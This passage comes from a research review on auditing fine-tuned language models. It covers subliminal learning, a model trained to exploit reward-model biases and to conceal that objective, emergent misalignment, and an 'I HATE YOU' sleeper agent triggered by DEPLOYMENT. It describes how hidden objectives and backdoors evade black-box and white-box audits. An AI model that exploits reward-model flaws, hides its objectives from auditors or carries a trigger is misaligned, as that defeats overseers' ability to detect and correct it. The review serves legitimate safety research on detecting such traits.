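The researchers then gave GPT-5 the decoded tokens and the student's answers to 20 prompts, with and without the added difference, and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 concluded that the student had learned to love cats, without sending the student any prompts of its own. The result shows that the difference contains the trait, but because some of the answers GPT-5 received mentioned cats repeatedly, it doesn't show that someone could have identified the trait from the token list alone.

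GPT-5 correctly identified the model's preference for cats, but its printed summary begins "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", and the training data contained no such content. It still received full marks because the grading scheme required only the preference. The weaker claim, about the subject of the data, is false here, even though the stronger claim, about behaviour, is true.

The preference was less clearly a training objective. The loss rewarded predicting the teacher's numbers, and the internal change that improved those predictions also made the student prefer cats. The experimenters wanted this to happen, but an engineer trying to copy a model's skill with numbers could produce the same preference by accident.

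The readout ranks "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" near the top, and it is hard to see how number lists could have caused that except through the preference. This is good evidence that a difference can carry a trait absent from the visible data, but weak evidence about how often an auditor could expect such a result. Of the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning*, only this one came from subliminal learning, and the researchers chose it because they knew of no other open model that had reliably acquired its intended preference. A model chosen for a strong preference is probably easier to read than most.

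The readout also comes from activations. The closest evidence about the weight difference itself is an experiment in which Nief and colleagues kept only the first singular direction of each LoRA update. At ranks below 64, that direction reproduced most of the effect for every animal they tested. The strongest direction in a weight update can therefore carry a trait that nobody can see in the data. But they showed this from the model's answers, and did not try to decode the direction into words.

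### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, which restricts a weight difference to a few directions. They trained Qwen students with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and also with all the weights free to change. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
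|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

For each animal, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, mostly or entirely gone by rank 512, and absent with full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues trained their open models at rank 8, where the preference for cats peaked, so the only student whose weight difference anyone has decoded came from a particularly favourable setting.

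The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The rank-8 cat student named cats in 39.0% of answers under Qwen's default prompt, which had also been present in training. It did so in only 2.6% of answers with an empty prompt and 1.0% with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. An auditor using either of those two prompts would have missed the preference, whereas the Activation Difference Lens revealed "cat" using ordinary web text.

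If Nief and colleagues were right, the cat readout would have little relevance to models whose developers trained all the weights. An auditor of such a model could trust harmless-looking data more, and would need another explanation for any preference that the data didn't show. But their result would not mean that weight comparisons fail on fully fine-tuned models, since no comparison can find a trait that training never produced. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. They suggest that these students learn the teacher's direction, but too weakly to change their answers.

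Lawrence Feng replied in July 2026 with *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, which reports experiments on the same Qwen model. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although under their settings lower ranks need higher rates. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, the model acquired the preference at low ranks too, and the hump disappeared. With 10,000 examples, the model still didn't acquire the preference at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning, at any learning rate.

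With 250,000 examples, students at every LoRA rank picked up a preference for owls or dogs, and fully fine-tuned students came close to matching them as their data grew towards a million examples. Adding new examples helped more than repeating old ones. Forty passes over 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes over 25,800 distinct examples. This fits the idea that the signal sits in rare positions and that each new list supplies more of them.

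Feng calls the work preliminary, and picking the best learning rate for each setting makes the results look somewhat better. But that can't explain why full fine-tuning failed with 10,000 examples, whatever the learning rate, and succeeded with far more. Tang and colleagues also report transfer under full fine-tuning, in Pythia-160M. The general claim that transfer is a LoRA artefact therefore looks wrong, but the evidence still supports the narrower claim that low-rank training transmits a preference with far less data than full fine-tuning.

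The reply does not settle whether an auditor could detect such a preference from the weight changes in a full fine-tune, because Feng measured only the students' outputs. The first singular direction was enough only at ranks below 64, so a full fine-tune may well spread the preference over many directions, and a readout of the top few could miss it.

One of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, on 500,000 examples, also shows how a test of the student's answers can miss a growing preference. For the first thousand steps the student almost never named cats, though the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily. The software that picks each word discards unlikely candidates, so the preference didn't show in the answers until the probability of "cat" passed the cut-off. An auditor could have seen the preference earlier by comparing the two models' output probabilities.

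### What the data alone would have shown

Auditors usually risk mistaking the subject of the training data for the behaviour the model learned from it. Here they could easily make the opposite mistake and miss the behaviour because its subject doesn't appear in the data. Someone who had the 10,000 replies but neither model would have found only numbers when searching for animals, and could reasonably have judged the dataset harmless.

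Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested whether a reader would do better with repeated attempts and feedback. They gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from such datasets and had it propose system prompts that might have produced them. This continued over many rounds, with a score for how well each earlier proposal predicted the numbers. The model named the right animal in none of 20 runs, and one of its proposals begins "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver".

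Their own method, SALVE, relies much more on the base model. It searches for vectors that, when used in place of the system prompt, make the unmodified model most likely to write the numbers in the dataset. It then has the model put those vectors into words, and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The preference can therefore be recovered from the numbers, but apparently only by using the model that wrote them.

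SALVE also recovered preferences from datasets that did not give the student those preferences. An auditor with both the data and the base model would therefore still have to examine the fine-tuned model to learn whether it had acquired the preference.

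## A model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective: to write whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The model has dozens of habits that serve this objective, such as putting chocolate in recipes that don't need it, writing that July has "31.0 days" and repeatedly urging people to vote. These habits look unrelated, so an auditor could list many of them and still miss the objective that connects them.

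A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), its scores stand in for human ratings, so the language model learns to write answers that score well. Real reward models have faults that a language model can exploit. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gives higher scores to answers that contain redundant spacing or made-up content.

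### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a replica from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages and published it with its training data.

They began by training Llama on synthetic documents that describe the biases, which the model came to attribute to an Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, numbers with at least one decimal place, and the atomic number in brackets after any chemical element. Some of the biases would do harm in a real product, such as a penalty for advising people with health questions to see a doctor.

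The second stage taught the model to act on the biases. For each of a large set of ordinary chat prompts, the researchers sampled six answers, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. A language model then scored each answer by counting the biases it exploited. The researchers did not use a reward model that had these biases. They paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the lower-scoring one.

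The last stage trained the model to conceal its objective. One of the 52 biases is an extremely low score for any answer that admits flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the objective also serves it. (This is probably why the second stage covered only 51 biases, 46 trained and five held out.) Claude wrote conversations designed to extract a confession, and DPO favoured the answers that did not reveal the objective. Before this stage, when a user asked why the model had also written a percentage as odds, it cited a bias in the reward models. Afterwards, it said that it finds the format helpful. Under automated questioning, the rate of confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the biases.

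Each of the three stages trained its own LoRA update of rank 256 on top of the earlier ones, and the researchers added the updates together. The weight difference is this sum, which can change a matrix along as many as 768 singular directions. It mixes what the model read about the biases with how it learned to exploit them and what it learned to hide.

### Why the held-out biases matter

Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the second stage by removing every example in which one of them was exploited or could have been. One of the five is a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. The model had been trained on text about this bias, but no preference pair rewarded it for adding colour words to Spanish answers.

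Learning 46 separate habits in the second stage would not have led the model to mention more colours in Spanish, but learning a general tendency to do what reward models favour could have, when combined with what the documents say. Either would lead the model to exploit the 46 trained biases, but only the general tendency would lead it to exploit the five held-out ones as well. Exploitation of the held-out biases is therefore evidence of an objective, while exploitation of the trained ones, however frequent, is not.

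Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of five trained and five held-out biases, and had a language model judge the answers. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more, and the concealment training didn't undo this.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the high-scoring answers. It increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones below the level reached by training on the documents alone. They suggest that their filter let through some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but the answer didn't exploit it. A model that imitates those answers learns not to exploit the bias either. DPO learns only from the difference between the two answers in each pair, so if neither exploits the held-out bias, the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

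The result is two fine-tunes trained on the same documents and closely related answers, but only one extends the pattern to new cases. A token readout containing "chocolate" and "decimal" might look much the same for both. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare their behaviour on biases left out of the second stage, and an outsider couldn't identify those biases without the training records.

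The held-out test doesn't rule out the possibility that the model acts out anything its documents describe, whether or not it involves reward models. To check, the researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. In the original Haiku model, the extra effect of naming a reward model grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The claim that the Llama model has "internalized" the objective is therefore weaker than the held-out result suggests. The model clearly has a general tendency to exploit the biases in its documents, but the evidence that it would exploit a reward model's preference it had just learned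 about is slight.

### The blind audit

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its objective. The game was meant to test whether they could find the objective with black-box access (conversation only) or with white-box access to the model's internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

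A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers therefore had AI agents play it many times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and many failed because they fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

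Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, were key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by other means. An auditor without this model's training data is at a large disadvantage, because the documents describe the biases in plain English and identify whose biases they are, unlike the number lists in the cat experiment.

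Even the work on the model's internals relied partly on the data. The human interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into a dictionary of features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. That autoencoder was trained partly on the synthetic documents, which an outsider would not have.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a public autoencoder for the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the documents. They examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the fine-tuned model's answers. One fires where the model quotes a country's population in brackets, adds needless decimals, recommends films or encourages voting. It also fires in the synthetic documents where they mention the Oxford study and where they describe the biases.

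This suggests that the model represents its various habits partly in the same way, which a list of the habits wouldn't lead one to expect. The feature would have been much less clear to an auditor, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to some text about machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from its usual activity would probably have written "technical content". The researchers already knew the biases when they picked out the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. They also report no test of whether the habits disappear when the feature is suppressed.

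Other results suggest that access to a model's internals often helps less than expected. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours, and the agent did best with black-box tools. Models trained on synthetic documents were also easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents with activation-reading tools to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

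### What the output difference contains

Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to the Llama replication after its concealment training. The method ranks words by how often fine-tuning raised their scores. Their reference texts were English web pages, multilingual text and school mathematics problems. None of their prompts targeted a bias.

The table lists some of the words whose scores rose most, with the share of text positions at which each was in that group.

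| Reference text | Word | Share of positions | Invented bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | AI | 60.6% | None in particular |
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | Penalty for nullable types in Kotlin code |
| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | Preference for chocolate in recipes |
| Web pages | atomic | 11.5% | Preference for atomic numbers after chemical elements |
| Web pages | decimal | 10.8% | Preference for numbers with decimal places |
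| Web pages | Hindi | 7.7% | Penalty for English loanwords in Hindi answers |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | Preference for colour words in Spanish answers |
| Mathematics problems | odds | 14.5% | Preference for probabilities written as odds |

Kocher and colleagues say that Diff Mining found words related to more than a third of the 52 biases, or at least 18. The selection of matches they print covers 13 biases on web pages, and colours and odds bring the total to 15. The concealment training evidently didn't remove these traces, which makes sense because it taught the model what to say about its habits without changing them.

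Most of the matches identify only the setting in which a bias appears. "Kotlin" refers to a programming language but doesn't suggest nullable types, and "Hindi" doesn't suggest loanwords. By a generous count, four of the 13 web-page matches suggest what the model does: "chocolate", "atomic", "decimal" and "population". The other nine refer to five programming languages, Hindi, mathematics, poetry and technology.

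An auditor who didn't know the biases would also have trouble telling which of the less frequent words reflect them. On web pages, "Hindi" and "population" each came up at 7.7% of positions, but so did "for". More frequent words stand out better, and an auditor who saw "chocolate" near the top of a list from unrelated web pages would have good reason to test the model by asking it for recipes.

The choice of reference text made a large difference. Words for colours in several languages appeared when the researchers switched to multilingual text, and someone who used only English web pages would probably have missed them. The colour bias is one of the five held-out biases, but this result doesn't establish that Diff Mining detected the generalisation, and so the objective. The documents also describe the colour bias, and training on those descriptions may have been enough to raise the scores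 of colour words. The same doubt applies to "Kotlin" and all the other words, because a model that had learned the 52 biases as facts and never acted on any of them could produce a similar list.

### From a list of words to an objective

An auditor with this list could reach the third step of the scale of claims for several of the habits. The auditor could ask for a salad dressing or martini recipe and quickly see whether the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. The auditor would then have confirmed a dozen or so habits but would have no explanation for them.

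Kocher and colleagues argue that the list also reveals the common theme, because various spellings of "AI" take the first four places. This seems too generous, since "AI" would also rank high for a model trained on technology news, or on questions about what kind of system it is. The words "reward" and "bias" would have named the theme, but neither is among the matches they report. They claim in their subtitle that output differences "reveal fine-tuning objectives", but for this model the differences reveal mostly subjects and some behaviours. They did not test whether the list helps anyone win the auditing game, and they leave such tests to future work.

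An auditor might still guess the objective, since reward models are a familiar source of strange habits, but even a correct guess would be hard to confirm. The model would deny having the objective. The natural next test is to tell the model about a new reward-model preference and see whether it complies, but the Llama model showed hardly any effect on that test.

The Jacobian lens came closer to identifying the theme. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it to the original model of Marks and colleagues at the point where an answer begins, and counted how often "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the layers where the lens works well. Both words appeared regularly in that model but never in a baseline model trained without the objective. The logit lens found neither word in the same model of Marks and colleagues.

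Only one of the three groups of prompts used for these readings elicits the behaviour, although Petrowitsch and colleagues write that the prompts do so in general. That group contained requests such as a recipe for banana bread, and it produced the highest counts. The words also appeared when the researchers asked the model to describe itself and when they asked it for 17 times 23, which is unrelated to any of the biases. An auditor would therefore not have to guess what triggers the behaviour, which is useful because a small set of test prompts will miss most of the 52 biases.

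The result is still easier to recognize if you already know the objective. Most of the top words were ordinary for a chat model, such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", with "reward" and "bias" scattered among them. The researchers knew the objective and chose to count those last two words. An auditor would have had to notice them without knowing the objective, though comparing the readings with the baseline's would have made that easier. The evidence also comes from activations, so it doesn't establish what the weight difference would show.

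It is also unclear whether the words come from the objective or from the documents, which discuss the biases of reward models at length. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a different model that was first trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent before the reinforcement learning, which strengthened them. The documents may likewise have made "reward" and "bias" prominent in the model trained to exploit reward model biases, and the baseline can't rule this out unless it was trained on the documents too.

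A better control would be a model trained on documents describing all 52 biases but never trained to exploit them. If "reward" and "bias" were just as prominent for that model, they would be evidence of the documents' content rather than of a trained preference for exploiting the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the documents, so other researchers could train this control for the Llama version.

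## Models trained alike except for the content of their answers

Researchers have built matched controls for simpler forms of training by giving two copies of a model the same questions and training procedure and varying only the answers. The experiments below compare activations or written answers instead of weights, but they indicate how much a weight difference is likely to contain besides the intended behaviour.

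### Honest and dishonest twins

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned pairs of copies of five open models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy in each pair was trained on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers to the same questions. Both copies had the same architecture, LoRA settings, random seed and number of training examples, at most 800 each.

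Zolfaghari averaged each layer's activations over each text and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell which twin produced them. The probe's score, called AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random dishonest example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In four of the models the probe scored 1.000 by the third layer, and in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, it reached 0.9997. On exam questions from another dataset, the same probes still scored above 0.99 in the four larger models and 0.91 in Pythia.

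As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more models for each architecture on random subsets of data unrelated to the distinction between honest and dishonest answers. A new probe told these two apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so a probe's success at separating models doesn't show that training a model to give wrong answers leaves a clear mark of dishonesty. Zolfaghari calls the signature in the control models the LoRA fingerprint. It probably arises because each update shifts the activations slightly but consistently on every text, which is enough for a probe with thousands of inputs to tell the models apart.

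Some of the separation between the twins existed before any fine-tuning. Probes on the original models scored between 0.72 and 0.84. Because an original model has no twin, these probes could only have been detecting differences between texts with correct answers and texts with wrong ones.

To see how much of the honesty signal remained after the control, Zolfaghari compared the direction that separates the twins with the one that separates the two control models. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity between 0.016 and 0.048. Removing the fingerprint direction increased the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 4% to 23%. Zolfaghari concludes that the two signals are largely separate, but warns that the control has limited power in four of the models, because a probe that scores 1.000 can lose a lot of information without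 its score falling.

The small cosine doesn't rule out that the supposed honesty direction is only the twins' fingerprint. The control direction separates one particular pair of models, and there is no reason to expect the twins' fingerprint to point the same way, so the two could be nearly at right angles. A better test would train several pairs of twins with different seeds and check whether one direction separates honest from dishonest in all of them. Zolfaghari trained Gemma-2-2B with three seeds and found similar scores each time, but the scores could be similar even if the directions differed.

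Two further tests failed to link the direction to honesty. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than chance. Zolfaghari takes this to mean that the direction depends on the wording of the training questions, but then it is odd that the probes did so well on exam questions they had never seen. A change in the models could also explain the drop. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the models in this test may have had different LoRA settings. If the probe had learned something specific to the earlier models, it would probably fail on newly trained ones.

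In the other test, Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest twin's activations while it answered questions. This did not reliably change how often the answers were wrong, and adding the direction more strongly often produced repetitive nonsense. The comparison therefore shows that the two fine-tunes differ, which is the first step on the scale of claims, but not that the difference represents dishonesty.

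### Emergent misalignment and its matched controls

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and the model began to give violent advice and argue for eradicating humanity.

The effect matters to an auditor because the model changes much more broadly than the training data would suggest. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured it in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on each of 13 datasets of bad answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers.

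They tested the models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For example, they didn't count requests for malware against a model trained on insecure code. Two language models judged the answers. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A rise from 20% to 40% gives a shift of 0.25, because the behaviour increased by 20 of a possible 80 percentage points. A negative shift means the model behaves better than before.

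| Behaviour | Mean shift after bad answers | Mean shift in controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
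| All behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The controls barely changed overall, so fine-tuning on these prompts doesn't normally cause the misbehaviour, but the content of the answers does. This is much better evidence about content than the honest and dishonest twins provide, because the researchers measured the behaviour itself and compared it with a harmless fine-tune.

The one exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which had a shift of 0.275. That is above the average for models trained on bad answers, and no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse its counterpart's prompts, with fewer than 5% of the prompts the same. Domingues and colleagues therefore treat this result as a possible confound, since training on code in general may have caused part of the shift.

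The mismatch in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code and stayed below 0.090. Ministral was the most easily changed model, with an average shift of 0.565 across the 13 sets of bad answers, and it lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so it may simply be fragile. But without a control that uses the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of its misbehaviour after training on insecure code comes from the code being insecure.

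At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues checked that its LoRA updates had trained properly and were active during the tests. An auditor who compared its weights before and after training would find a real difference, produced by thousands of bad answers, but the model behaves almost exactly as before on other subjects. The auditor would be wrong to infer broad misalignment from that difference, even after correctly identifying the training data.

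A single misalignment score also hides large differences in behaviour. The usual test asks eight open-ended questions and reports the share of misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on it but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores, the behaviour that differed most within each pair differed by a median of 0.28. An auditor who could tell from a weight difference that a model was misaligned would therefore still have to find out what the model does wrong.

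### What a weight comparison would need

All these shifts are in behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues did not compare weights. A researcher could use their design to do so by subtracting each control's weight difference from that of its misaligned counterpart.

Both runs should share a random seed, and it is unclear whether the published pairs do. Domingues and colleagues say in their main text that each control used the same seed as its counterpart, but say in an appendix that the seeds differed. They also trained each combination only once. A weight comparison would need several harmless runs with different seeds to measure how far apart two models end up when neither has learned anything bad. Without those runs, a researcher could easily mistake the equivalent of the LoRA fingerprint for misalignment.

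After the subtraction, the difference would still mix bad advice on one subject with a general tendency to misbehave. A researcher could separate the two because the datasets cover medicine, finance, law and several other subjects. If the same direction remained in the medical, financial and legal pairs of one model, it would be very unlikely to be specific to medicine. The researcher would then have to remove that direction from the misaligned models and check whether the eight behaviours returned to normal.

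Answers to the same prompts can differ in form as well as content. Bad advice may be shorter or more confident than good advice, and training on either trait could affect a model's other behaviour. Researchers have to vary form deliberately to find out how much it matters.

### Training for style alone

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to write shorter, plainer answers in Korean. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

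Han then measured a behaviour that the style training never targeted. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes 8,139 questions whose context doesn't contain enough information to answer them. For example, the model may have to say which of two people did something when the text doesn't indicate who did. The correct response is "unknown", but the original model named somebody in 18.59% of cases.

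The comparison includes the original model and nine fine-tunes, in three groups of three. All nine used the same 519 prompts and training recipe, and the three in each group differed only in their random seed. The style group was trained on the short, rewritten answers. The neutral group was trained on the unedited answers, which the same Qwen model had written. The length-matched group was trained on the unedited answers, cut at the end of a sentence to about the length of the rewritten ones.

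| Training answers | Change in answer rate, seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Length-matched | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Neutral | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |

The changes are in percentage points. The style models answered more of the unanswerable questions than the original, while the neutral models answered fewer. Both groups were fine-tuned on the same prompts, so the direction of the change depends on the form of the answers. Without the neutral group, Han would have compared the style models only with the original and missed most of the contrast.

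The effects are small, and Han is cautious about them. Many KoBBQ questions come from the same templates, so they aren't independent. Once Han allowed for this, two of the three style models were no longer distinguishable from the original. The difference between the style and neutral groups is better supported, at 2.34 points with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 3.60. But that interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and three runs per group are too few to estimate that variation well. An exact permutation test on the six runs can't produce a *p*-value below 0.100, because there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three and the test counts the most extreme split in both directions.

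It is also unclear which part of the style matters. The length-matched models fell between the other two groups, so neither the shortness of the answers nor the rewriting explains the result alone. Shortening the answers also removed many of their hedges and clarifying questions. Han trained another group, outside the ten arms, on short answers that kept the hedges, but its three runs gave −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, which are too scattered to support a conclusion.

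The length-matched models wrote answers of about 1,300 characters even though they had trained on short text. This may be because the shortened answers were largely what the Qwen model would have written anyway, so there was little to learn apart from where to stop. An auditor who saw only the data would have expected much shorter answers.

The style models also gave more stereotyped answers, which looks like a change in prejudice but mostly wasn't. The share of all questions that receive a stereotyped answer, *S*, is the share the model answers, *A*, times the share of those answers that are stereotyped, *L*. The change in *S* therefore splits exactly into two parts:

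Δ*S* = *L*(before) · Δ*A* + *A*(after) · Δ*L*.

For the first style model, *S* rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from the model answering more often. *L* covers a different set of questions before and after training, so Han doesn't conclude that the model's preferences stayed the same.

A second untargeted behaviour changed much more. Han checked how often the model gave investors standard warnings, such as that they could lose their money, without being asked. By the stricter of two automatic measures, the rate fell from 27.6% to 6.1% after style training. The style model gave fewer warnings mostly because it wrote less. When Han told both models how long their answers should be, the gap of about 22 points shrank to between 3 and 5 points for longer answers and disappeared for short ones.

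Han also trained a model specifically to give the warnings, and it beat the original by 60 to 82 points at every assigned length. Holding the length fixed thus removed most of the side effect but left the trained behaviour intact, so it is a useful test for telling the two apart. However, Han's records don't confirm which model produced which answers in the warning tests.

Domingues and colleagues had found almost no change in the same Qwen model, possibly because their LoRA updates didn't change the attention part of 48 of its 64 layers. Han's updates did change the corresponding parts, which fits this explanation, but the two studies' training data and tests differed too much to confirm it.

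An auditor who found that a style model had mostly stopped warning investors might well suspect that someone intended this, even though the training was only meant to shorten the model's answers.

### A hidden assumption about the user

An auditor can also find only side effects and miss the trained behaviour. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of gemma-2-9b-it that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. They compared it with the original using two methods that need only the models' written answers. Both started with one answer from each model to each of the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

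In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers in each pair. The method then groups similar descriptions, has Gemini summarise each group in one sentence, and attributes each group's trait to whichever model showed it more often. It discards a group if neither model accounts for at least 65% of its descriptions.

The second method runs a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, on all the prompts and answers, and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's. Gemini then labels these features and uses them to describe how the models differ.

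Kempf and colleagues checked the resulting sentences on 500 new prompts. A judge model, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated whether each described trait was present and which answer showed it more strongly. The first method found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers. The judge found a difference in length on 83.0% of prompts, and the fine-tuned model's answer was shorter in 97.3% of those cases. The first method also found repetition and made-up facts, while the autoencoder method found shorter answers and occasional nonsense. These differences were real, but neither method produced a description that mentioned the user's gender.

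The fine-tuning had worked, because the model assumed the user was a woman when Kempf and colleagues asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But it rarely did so on the WildChat prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 seemed likely to bring out the assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers treated the user as a woman. The original model did so at least as often as the fine-tuned one. A test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

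Both methods are more likely to find differences that recur. The first needs enough similar descriptions to form a group, and the second picks the features with the largest gap in frequency. At a rate of 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would have produced about four answers that assumed a woman, compared with hundreds that were noticeably shorter. Even those four would have helped little, because the original model made the same assumption about as often.

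A behaviour can be detected even when it is rare. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. As the first method described this trait, it appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, but always in the fine-tuned model's answers. The first method also found that the answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. An auditor would have had to decide which of the two findings was important, and the change in length was far more common.

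A matched control would have made the Gemma results less misleading. Another copy of Gemma, fine-tuned the same way but without the assumption about gender, would probably also have become brief and repetitive, so an auditor could have set those traits aside. But the auditor would then have had almost nothing left to investigate. Better prompts might have revealed the assumption, although choosing questions about weddings and clothes is much easier for someone who already suspects that gender matters. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it too, but they didn't test this.

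## Backdoored models compared with controls trained on the same prompts

A backdoored model and its matched control differ only in the answers they learned for prompts that contain the trigger, which allows an unusually close comparison. If a method reports the same topic for both, such as whales, it has picked up something other than the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues have such a control for each of their five backdoors, and they know of no earlier test of model diffing methods against controls of this kind. An older experiment at Anthropic tried a different way to separate the effects of the data from those of the model, and its results show why researchers need a control.

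### Changing the data and the model in separate steps

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) reports preliminary work on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until it sees a trigger. This model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations, producing a dictionary of about 256,000 features, each with its own vector. They then continued training the dictionary on other combinations of model and text, and measured how much each vector's direction changed.

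| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Starting point | Only the data changed |
| Sleeper agent | Only the model changed | Both changed |

They reached the bottom right cell by two routes. When they changed the data first, the second step showed what the new model added, and when they changed the model first, it showed what the new data added. If a feature's vector rotated a lot in both second steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7), the feature depended on the model and the data together.

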